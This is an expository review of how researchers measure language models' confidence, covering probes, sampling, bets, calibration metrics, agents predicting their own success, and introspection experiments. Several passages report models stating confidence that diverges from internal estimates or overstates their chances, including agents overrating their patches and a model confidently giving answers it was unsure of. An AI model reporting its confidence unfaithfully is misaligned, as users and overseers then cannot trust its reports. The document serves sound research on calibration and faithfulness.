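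Even at a temperature of 1, how often a model gives an answer may not match its credence in that answer. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 0.8 and has to answer yes or no will say yes every time. A model that reasons its way to 0.8 and then picks the likelier option would also give the same answer in all 30 samples.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which they are not if they share a reasoning trace. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each trace. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between traces. If the same proportion held for 30 answers, with five drawn from each of six traces, those answers would carry about as much information as 10 independent ones.

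### Probes

Researchers need access to the model's activations to use probes, and must train the probes first. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for networks that recognise images, and Azaria and Mitchell later applied them to language models.

To build one, a researcher collects true and false statements, runs each through the model and records the activations at one layer and one token. The token is usually the last in the statement, because a model of this kind reads from left to right and the activations at earlier tokens cannot reflect the words that follow. The simplest common probe is logistic regression, which *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applies to a list of 4,096 activations. It computes

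score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0. A mass-mean probe instead sets w to the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones.

The researcher then tests the probe on statements it has not seen. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) used 80% of its statements for training and 20% for testing. It found that logistic regression and another linear method were more accurate than a small neural network, and that accuracy peaked in the model's middle layers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe on layer 12 of Llama 3 8B that classified clear truths and falsehoods with 94% accuracy. The best layer varies with the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) used layer 12 or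 13 in smaller Llama models and layer 33 in one with 70 billion parameters.

High accuracy on such a test is not enough, because the test statements closely resemble the training statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative statements classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, however, the same probes scored true negated statements as false and false ones as true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A researcher who chose the earliest layer with a good test score would therefore have built a probe that got the model's beliefs backwards on negated statements.

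A probe can also pick up features of its training data that have nothing to do with truth. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced a truth probe to features in the model's activations and found that one responded to proper names and academic institutions, while others detected falsehood. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* reports that probe performance varies widely by academic subject. For one version of Llama 3.1, a non-linear probe had an AUC of 0.84 in anatomy and 0.61 in abstract algebra. AUC is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

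Better checks of a truth probe hold out whole subjects, sentence forms or datasets from the training data. Truth probes are trained mostly on general facts, but a probe used on an agent must also work on claims about a particular program whose truth nobody yet knows, such as "this test will pass". Before relying on the probe, a researcher would want to test it on many predictions from earlier runs, including some that turned out to be wrong.

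Even when the probe works, its score is hard to interpret as a credence. If the training facts are easy, most scores will be close to 0 or 1. A score of 0.8 for the agent's test then means that the activations look somewhat like those for true statements, not necessarily that the agent's credence is 0.8.

### Choices and bets

A choice can limit the range of a model's credence without any question about probability. Suppose a bet gains r points if an event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. With a credence of p, the expected gain is p × r − (1 − p) × 1, which is positive when

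p > 1 / (r + 1)

Smolin and Wilder use bets with r equal to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which have thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. If the agent accepts the bet that gains 9 points but declines the one that gains 4, its credence should lie between 10% and 20%, and more bets narrow that range.

This inference assumes that the model optimises for points and applies the payoffs correctly. Zong and colleagues told models that they would gain 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong one and gain 0.4 for "I don't know". An agent that maximised its expected points would answer only if its credence p in the answer was above 0.7, because the expected score from answering, p − (1 − p), has to exceed 0.4. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got about 65% of those right. Either its credences were too high or it did not apply the 0.7 threshold, and its choices alone don't show which. The prompt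 also asked for a confidence rating and urged honesty and humility, and these instructions could have affected the choices too.

Asking for a probability and a diagnosis in separate conversations avoids any assumption about payoffs. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (February 2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues applied this test to Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1, and GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning. Two of the four tasks, on structural heart disease and diabetes, used real patient data. The other two, on the causes of fever and of crying in children, used probability models built by a pediatric specialist.

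Each task used 200 sampled cases, and every query was repeated five times. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. If its stated probability reflected all the information behind that decision, knowing the decision as well as the probability would not help predict the patient's true condition.

The choice added information in all 16 combinations of model and task, though usually a modest amount. Including the choice reduced the squared error of the predictions by about 5% on average for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Among the four tasks, the reduction was largest for heart disease (16%) and smallest for fever (2%).

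Yamin and colleagues conclude that the stated probabilities are imperfect summaries of what the models use. Rounding might account for part of this. A model with credences of 0.84 and 0.88 for two patients may state 85% for both and still be more likely to diagnose the second. Its choices would then reflect a difference that is missing from the stated numbers, even though each patient's diagnosis and stated probability came from the same credence.

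Choices should also shift towards diagnosing the condition as the stated probability rises. They clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations. In 6 others, the result was compatible with no shift in at least part of the range, and Llama 4 Scout's choices in the fever task violated the requirement. In a separate check, the models stated probabilities again after reading that squared error would determine their score. Under that rule, a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by stating its actual credence. The new instruction changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek R1's stated probabilities about as much as repeating the original question did, but Llama 4 Scout's changed considerably more.

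A final test checked whether the models' stated probabilities were coherent. The probability of a disease must equal the average of its probabilities with and without a given symptom, weighted by how likely the symptom is. In a hypothetical case, a model that gives the disease a probability of 0.5 with the symptom and 0.1 without it, and gives the symptom a probability of 0.6, should put the disease at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. All the models typically broke this rule by more than a statistical predictor trained on the real frequencies did. Models that did well on the tests of choice did not always do well on this one, so a model's stated probabilities can guide its behaviour even when they break the laws of probability.

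Smolin and Wilder treat the probability a model states as one of several imperfect measurements of its belief. They asked language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the outcomes of social-science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden opponent. The models had to give a probability for some questions and a decision for others. Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model to find a single number per case that could account for all the answers.

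For the most capable models, one hidden number accurately predicted answers it had not been fitted to. It usually ranked the answers in a pair of cases correctly between 80% and 95% of the time. For the best models, a single stated probability retained over 90% of this predictive performance. This is good evidence that stated probabilities track something that also guides choices, at least in one-step decisions about a yes-or-no question. It is weaker evidence that their absolute values are right, because Smolin and Wilder used the stated probabilities to set the scale of the hidden number.

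Their results also show that bets can make a model's credence look lower than it is. They presented the same decision as a bet, as a pair of costs for the two kinds of error, and as a probability threshold. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to act when the decision was a bet. If such a model refuses a bet that is worth taking at any credence above 10%, its credence might still be 15%. These differences were largely absent in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

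### Asking before and after the evidence

To find out whether the agent's credence changed when the test failed, a researcher needs estimates from before and after the result. If both are requested in the same conversation, the first answer becomes part of the text from which the model produces the second. An agent that has written "80%" may stay near that figure to be consistent, or go well below it because people usually lower an estimate after bad news. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a 2026 finding that models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Asking for an estimate can also change what the agent does next, for example by prompting it to prepare for a failure it would otherwise have ignored.

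When using separate conversations, the researcher copies the agent's text up to just before the result, adds the question, records the answer and discards the copy. The researcher asks the same question in a second copy that also includes the result. Neither copy contains an earlier estimate, so any difference between the answers comes from the result or from random sampling.

The two copies should contain the same reasoning up to the result. If the model instead reasoned afresh from the original task each time, it might reach different degrees of belief before it saw any evidence, as Smolin and Wilder's experiment with traces suggests. If a provider hides the full trace, the researcher may not be able to make an exact copy. Both copies should also include anything the agent wrote unprompted, such as "this should pass now", because that text was already in its context when it received the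 result.

Detecting a small change in belief takes many samples. With 30 answers before the evidence and 30 after, and estimates near 0.2, the standard deviation is about 0.07 for each estimate and about 0.10 for the difference between them. A rise from 0.22 to 0.30 could easily be due to chance.

| Procedure | Calculation | Access needed | Main biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | p(True) / (p(True) + p(False)) | Token probabilities | Preference for one answer word; a preceding trace can settle the answer |
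| Stated number | (c − l) / (u − l) | Text only | Round values and the ends of the scale |
| Repeated sampling | (k + 1) / (n + 2) | Text only, many runs | Temperature; always giving the likelier answer; shared traces |
| Probe | 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)) | Activations and labelled statements | Cues specific to the training data; poor transfer to new kinds of claim |
| Choices or bets | p above or below 1 / (r + 1) | Text only, several choices | Unknown preferences; wording of the decision |

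## Calibration: whether confidence matches accuracy

Once researchers have a number for a model's credence in each of its claims, the simplest check is to compare those numbers with how often the claims are true. A model is calibrated if the claims to which it gives a credence of 0.8 are true about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other value. Since a calibrated model should still be wrong about one in five of the claims it gives a credence of 0.8, a test needs many answers that someone can check, not just one.

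### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It states a confidence of 0.9 in 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and 0.6 in the other 100, of which 55 are right. A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers against confidence, and a calibrated model's points would lie on the diagonal. This model's points, (0.9, 0.70) and (0.6, 0.55), are both below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence.

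Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

For this model it is 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.125.

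Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that the result depends on the choice of bins. If 80 of the answers at 0.6 had been right, the model would have been overconfident by 0.2 at one level and underconfident by 0.2 at the other. A separate bin for each level would give an ECE of 0.2, but a single bin covering both would give zero because the errors cancel.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states c, the expected penalty is

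(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on c, so the model does best by stating p. A score with this property is called proper. The model in the example scores 0.25, the same as if it had stated 0.5 every time.

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the earlier probe tests. Here it is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. The example has 125 right answers and 75 wrong ones, so there are 9,375 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 3,150 pairs and ties in 4,575, so the AUROC is (3,150 + 2,287.5) / 9,375 = 0.58, slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Only the order of the confidences matters, so subtracting 0.2 from all of them would leave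 the AUROC at 0.58.

### What a calibrated model may lack

A model that always states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because it gives every answer the same confidence, which can't help anyone decide which answers to check. A second model with the same accuracy might state 0.9 for half its answers and get 90% of them right, then state 0.5 for the rest and get 50% of them right. It is equally well calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.74, and its Brier score is 0.17, compared with the first model's 0.21.

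Calibration tests also score credences one at a time, so they don't show whether a credence changed correctly. An agent might give each of its repairs a 0.7 chance of working, both before and after seeing the test results. If 70% of its repairs work, it is calibrated at both points, even though it ignored the evidence.

These tests also don't show whether a stated number reflects anything inside the model. A model could learn to write "60%" after a certain kind of question without estimating its chances of getting that particular question right. An overconfident number might also accurately reflect an overconfident internal estimate. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which its model Opus 5 had confidently stated answers it was unsure of. Identifying such cases requires a measure of the model's uncertainty separate from what it states, which a comparison with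 the right answers doesn't provide. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal signal of accuracy and its stated confidence lie along nearly perpendicular directions in the activations.

### A forecaster's stated probabilities and its activations

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with a probe. They used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to predict news events. A typical prompt contains a question, such as where a court hearing will take place, and five news articles. The model reasons, then gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right.

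The model was overconfident, with an accuracy of about 37% and an average stated confidence near 50%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 made its repeated answers to the same question less consistent. The share matching the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, but its average stated confidence barely changed.

Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether an answer would be correct. After trying all 36 layers and several points in the reasoning trace, they chose a probe that uses layer 21 activations from late in the trace. On 3,020 test answers, the probe's ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probabilities. The stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5, but answers the model gave a probability of 0.75 were correct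 only 44% of the time, and those it gave 0.93 only 70%.

The probe and the stated probabilities were about equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones (discrimination), but the probe's probabilities matched accuracy more closely (calibration). A user could correct much of the difference without access to activations, by using a table that converts a stated 0.93 to 0.70 and a stated 0.75 to 0.44. This would keep the answers in the same order, so their AUROC would not change.

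Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The result on this model only weakly supports that. The probe was trained on graded forecasts, which show how often answers like these prove right, so its calibration could come from that training. Equal AUROCs also don't show that the probe and the model's stated confidence rank the answers the same way, since they could misrank different pairs of answers.

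An experiment on competition mathematics applied a similar correction to the stated confidence. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained to be calibrated, the corrected stated confidence was better calibrated than the probe, with an ECE of 0.125 against 0.143. The probe still separated correct from incorrect answers better than the best alternative, a method based on token probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865.

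Two general-purpose models provide better evidence that activations can contain information missing from the stated number. The probe's ECE was 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air, compared with 0.287 and 0.255 for their stated probabilities. Its AUROC was also about 0.1 higher on both models, a gain that no order-preserving conversion table could produce. Some traces already contained an answer or a probability that the probe could have picked up. After Sarfati and colleagues removed these, the AUROC advantage remained clear for GLM-4.5-Air but not for GLM-4.7-Flash.

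The forecaster's probe was less well calibrated on unfamiliar material. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose to 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera, which was still lower than the 0.178 for the stated probabilities.

Sarfati and colleagues also measured how confidence changed when they removed one news article at a time. In 460 of 1,303 comparisons, the stated probability moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of those 460, the reasoning trace changed no more than it would between repeated runs. Across these comparisons and 489 others in which they inserted a misleading article, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability 84% of the time. This suggests that a stated probability can change in response to evidence missing from the accompanying explanation, but it doesn't show that the internal estimate caused the change.

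Much of the stated confidence was also present before the reasoning began. When a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family was made to answer without a reasoning trace, its confidence had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the confidence it stated after reasoning.

### Early findings and the effects of post-training

Early results were more favourable. According to a summary by Calibration Ledger, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that pretrained models were well calibrated about their own knowledge, and that larger models did better. They measured token probabilities, such as the probability a model assigned to "True" when judging its own answer.

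Stated numbers became more important as companies released post-trained models and often withheld token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite Tian and colleagues (2023) among those who found that such models' stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than their raw probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2024), who studied models through their text output alone, found frequent overconfidence that tends to lessen in more capable models, according to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites the same work to support the view that stated confidence imitates the language of the training text.

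Post-training can damage calibration even as it improves accuracy, as OpenAI documented for GPT-4. Pretraining scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, which is a proper score. Much post-training instead rewards a right answer and gives nothing for a wrong one, so a confident error scores no worse than a tentative one. If "I don't know" also scores zero, a guess with a 20% chance of being right does better, with an expected score of 0.2 points. Graders may also prefer answers that agree with the user, which can train a model to express confidence unrelated to accuracy.

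### Current models on difficult questions

A model can look well calibrated on one test and badly calibrated on another. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some required arithmetic or spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 0.25 gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103 each, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

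A low Brier score partly reflects accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual score was lower, which shows that its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones.

Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question. But it was poorly calibrated on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. An encyclopedia entry on the exam lists its accuracy as 34% and its calibration error as 46 percentage points in February 2026. This measure resembles ECE, but it takes the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more.

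How the exam's organisers chose questions probably explains part of the contrast. They accepted a question only if several leading models failed it, or did no better than chance if it was multiple choice. This removes questions that similar models would have answered confidently and correctly, but keeps those they answer confidently and wrongly. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, and an outside investigation suggested that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong.

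Prompts and refusals affect the results too. With their payoff prompt, Zong and colleagues reduced GPT-5 mini's ECE from 0.172 to 0.104 without retraining it. They asked for a best guess whenever the model declined to answer, so that hard questions stayed in the test. Refusal rates differ even between versions of a model. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

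### Agents that predict their own success

Calibration for an agent usually concerns whether a whole task will succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks. One agent wrote a patch, and a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent made one estimate before the work, using the task description and existing code, and another afterwards, using the finished patch.

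| Model | Actual success | Predicted from the patch | AUROC before the work | AUROC from the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the patch did not improve discrimination for any of the three models. AUROC was lower for all three, but the differences are too small to be reliable with 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the assessor and distracts it from the task's difficulty.

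For GPT-5.2-Codex, telling the assessor to look for bugs lowered its estimates and reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30. But the estimates fell by about the same amount for good patches as for bad ones, so the assessor got no better at telling them apart. Fitting a simple correction to the original estimates reduced ECE to 0.01.

The fall in estimates during the work was similarly uninformative. Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell similarly on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed.

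Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend: the Claude Sonnet models they tested became more overconfident as they worked. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because this study asked the working agent itself for its confidence after every tool call, and used different models and easier tasks. In another experiment, they offered models nine coding contracts in a row, chosen so that each model could complete about half, and reported the result of every contract the model accepted. All the models continued to predict success more than half the time, although some became less overconfident.

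Overconfidence also appears before an agent starts a task. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read descriptions of command-line tasks and predicted their own success. On the easier of two task sets, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38.

Tools can raise or lower a model's confidence in its wrong answers. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared a 3-billion-parameter model's confidence with and without tools on questions it got wrong either way. On one set of factual questions, average confidence rose from 0.88 without tools to 0.95 after training with web search. On a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 0.97 to 0.89 after training with a tool that runs code. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to search results being noisy, while running code gives definite feedback. However, the tools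 were tested on different subjects. Confidence in wrong answers is also only part of calibration, since search might have raised confidence in right answers too, which would be appropriate.

### Training agents to be calibrated

Post-training can improve calibration if the reward depends on the stated confidence as well as the answer. One such reward gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the confidence. Xuan and colleagues point out that right and wrong answers both score zero under this reward when stated with zero confidence. They designed a reward under which every right answer scores higher than any wrong one. Training search agents with calibration rewards reduced ECE by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17%. The rise in AUROC means the agents got better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, rather than only lowering their confidence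 overall.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to state, with each action, the probability that its whole attempt would succeed. On simulated household tasks, ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Hathidara then examined what the improved confidence reflected. Confidence can be higher in successful attempts because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well, or because of how far it has progressed.

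In tests on recorded attempts at the household tasks, a predictor that used only the step number and output length had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.681 for the trained agent's confidence. Hathidara also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, to separate task difficulty from the progress of a particular attempt. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it had more trouble telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. When such an agent expresses doubt halfway through a task, it may therefore be reflecting how hard tasks of that kind usually are, rather than updating its estimate in response to what has just happened.

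## Whether stated confidence reports an internal estimate

Faithfulness depends on whether what a model says about its state matches that state, whereas calibration depends on how often the model is right. A model can have either property without the other. The table below describes an agent whose repairs work 60% of the time, with invented figures for its internal estimate.

| | Stated confidence fits the success rate | Stated confidence is too high |
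|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Estimate 0.6, states 60% | Estimate 0.9, states 90% |
| Unfaithful | Estimate 0.9, states 60% | Estimate 0.6, states 90% |

An agent that estimates a 0.9 chance that its repairs will work but states 60% would pass a calibration test if 60% of them work. Post-training could produce such an agent by rewarding lower stated confidence without changing the internal estimate. Users would know how often its repairs work, but they could misjudge what it will do next, since it might skip a backup that an estimate of 0.6 would justify. An overconfident agent that states 90% needs a better estimate if its internal estimate is also 0.9, but only needs to report its estimate accurately if that estimate is 0.6.

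To be faithful, an agent's stated confidence must match its internal estimate for each claim. If an agent estimates a 90% chance of success for half its repairs and 30% for the rest, but always states 60%, its stated confidence matches its average estimate but not its estimate for any individual repair.

### What a report requires beyond agreement

A description can also match a state by accident. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researcher Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without inspecting its architecture. Lindsey therefore sets three requirements beyond accuracy. The description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced different words (grounding). That influence must not run through the model's earlier output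 (internality). And the model must represent the fact about its state internally before or while it writes, and an impulse to say a particular word does not count as such a representation.

Grounding requires that an agent's remarks about its credences causally depend on those credences. Internality requires that the agent not arrive at these remarks by reading its own earlier output. This is harder to satisfy because an agent can often infer from its transcript what it must have thought, as Gemini 3 could after its search.

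### Following a confidence rating back to its source

A model might work out a confidence rating only when asked, or it might assess every answer as it goes and use that assessment later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, tested these possibilities mainly on Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model built by their employer, Google DeepMind. The model first answered trivia questions. A second prompt gave it each question with its answer, followed by a line break and a request to choose, without reasoning, one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings were moderately informative, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

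Activations at the line break cannot depend on the request for a rating that follows, so if they contain a confidence estimate, the model computed it before processing that request. However, the prompt opens by introducing an answer that the model gave earlier, which might itself lead the model to assess that answer.

Kumaran and colleagues looked for where confidence was represented by subtracting the average activations on low-confidence questions from those on high-confidence ones, then adding the resulting direction at different tokens and layers. At the line break, this steering raised or lowered the stated confidence most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model gave its rating, the effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break or the one just before the answer.

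They also replaced the answer's tokens with an average from other answers, which reduced confidence to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations only at the line break, in layer 25, recovered about 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none.

A swap experiment makes it less likely that these results arise because the line break holds a record of the answer, from which the model works out its confidence afterwards. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the line-break activations for a question with a high confidence rating with those from a question with a low one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same. The opposite swap raised it. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar ratings, which served as a baseline for the disruption that any foreign activations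 would cause.

In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention, the mechanism by which a network brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. With a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, blocking the last token's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking its attention to an irrelevant token. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. This is good evidence that information about confidence reaches the last token from the line break, but most ratings did not change, so it probably takes other routes as well. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct route had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that in this case the information passes through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between.

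The stored assessment reflects more than how probable the answer's tokens were. Six measures of those probabilities, including their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. A researcher who treated token probability as the model's internal confidence would therefore judge its ratings rather unfaithful, though they may accurately reflect something else. Kumaran and colleagues think the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

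Results were similar in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers, swapping the line-break activations still shifted the ratings, but replacing them with an average had no effect. Information about confidence was spread through the reasoning trace, especially towards its end, so the model could still draw on it from other positions. An agent that writes long traces may likewise have no single location where a researcher can read its confidence.

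The steering direction came from what the model went on to say, so these experiments show that the model's words have a cause earlier in its computation, but not how closely that cause corresponds to the truth.

### Accuracy and confidence in different directions

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, by Miranda Miao and Lyle Ungar, examines whether a model's stated confidence reports an internal estimate. They studied pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. In one prompt they asked only for an answer, and in another they asked how confident the model was that it could solve a problem and told it not to solve it.

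A probe used activations at the end of the answer-only prompt to predict how often the model would answer the question correctly across 50 attempts. In Qwen, its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The cosine between the two probes' weights, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was below 0.04 in every layer.

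Two quantities can be related even if their probe directions are perpendicular. If a model's activations were just two numbers and each probe read one of them, the probes would be perpendicular, but their readings would still be correlated if the two numbers usually rose and fell together. Miao and Ungar checked for such correlation and found that the most closely correlated combinations of the two sets of directions had a correlation of at most 0.40, and between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers. When they removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. In these models, then, stated confidence is weakly linked to the information about accuracy.

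The size of the link depends on the method and the prompt. Miao and Ungar also computed each direction as the difference between average activations, high minus low. On the confidence-only prompt, the cosine between the confidence and success directions reached 0.26. On a prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution, it fell to −0.63, meaning that the two directions pointed largely away from each other. Miao and Ungar attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But their prompt asked for the rating first, and they report using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Any interference would therefore have come from the instruction to solve the problem or from preparing to solve it.

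Miao and Ungar conclude that the models know when they are likely to be wrong and fail to express it. But as with the news forecaster, a probe trained on graded answers can find information that the model never uses. When they steered along the confidence direction, Mistral's average rating on mathematics problems moved from 65% to as low as 23% or as high as 99%. They did not report steering along the accuracy direction to see whether the model's behaviour depended on it. If it does not, it is hard to call that information the model's credence, and a confidence rating that omits it would not be unfaithful.

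### How both findings can be true

Kumaran and colleagues traced the model's stated confidence back to an internal state, and Miao and Ungar compared the state behind stated confidence with the best available predictor of accuracy. A model could assess its answer, store that assessment and report it faithfully, even if other activations contained better information that the assessment didn't use. That model would belong with the agent in the table that estimates 0.9 and states 90%.

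The timing also differed, since Gemma rated an answer it could inspect, whereas Miao and Ungar's models rated their chances before attempting the problem. A model can check whether an answer in its context fits the question, but before it has an answer it has only the question to go on, and its guess about its own ability may be little more than a familiar phrase.

Post-training may matter too, since Miao and Ungar's main results come from models without it. Size is a less likely explanation, because Kumaran and colleagues found their pattern in the post-trained version of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. That version's ratings had an AUROC of 0.65, so they distinguished right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, even though the model had a stored assessment. Researchers would have to apply both analyses to one model with the same prompt to settle the matter.

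### Whether a model knows itself better than its siblings

If a model has access to its own states, its statements should predict those states better than they predict the states of a similar model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, built a test on this idea and ran it on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other not. For each pair they computed

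direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

stated preference = log P("1") − log P("2")

The direct preference compares the probabilities of the two sentences as strings. The stated preference compares the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2" when a prompt asks, for instance, which is the better English sentence. These reply probabilities are averaged over both orders of presentation.

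Models proficient in English will agree about most sentences, so a match between a model's stated and direct preferences could come from shared knowledge. Song and colleagues therefore kept only the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of models disagreed. They measured how strongly each model's stated preferences correlated with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model. Some of the other models had been trained in the same way as the model being tested, but from a different random starting point.

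The correlations between models' answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. They were lower between unrelated models, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched a closely related model's. In a regression that accounted for how similar the models' direct preferences were, comparing a model's answers with its own probabilities showed no advantage.

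This is a well-designed test, though its first experiment bears only indirectly on confidence. A sentence that people rarely write can still be grammatical, so a model could judge grammar well without consulting string probabilities, and it would not be misreporting any belief. The second experiment is less open to this objection. Models had to choose which of two words better continued a text, which is close to what token probabilities measure, and the texts included random strings of words with no right answer. Song and colleagues again found no advantage for a model's answers about itself. They acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

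The same comparison would be useful for stated confidence. If a model's ratings predicted a sibling model's errors as well as its own, they would probably reflect the difficulty of the questions. The swap experiment on Gemma provides a different kind of evidence because it changed the model's internal state while keeping the question the same.

### Detecting an altered state

In experiments first published in 2025, Lindsey also altered a model's internal state. He recorded a Claude model's activations when it was asked to talk about a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for that word. He told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations and asked whether it detected one, adding the pattern while the model processed the prompt and replied.

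Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before naming the word and then identified it correctly, which excludes cases in which the model noticed the word in its own output and inferred the rest. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injected patterns also produced no extra affirmative answers to unrelated questions, so they did not simply make the model more inclined to say yes.

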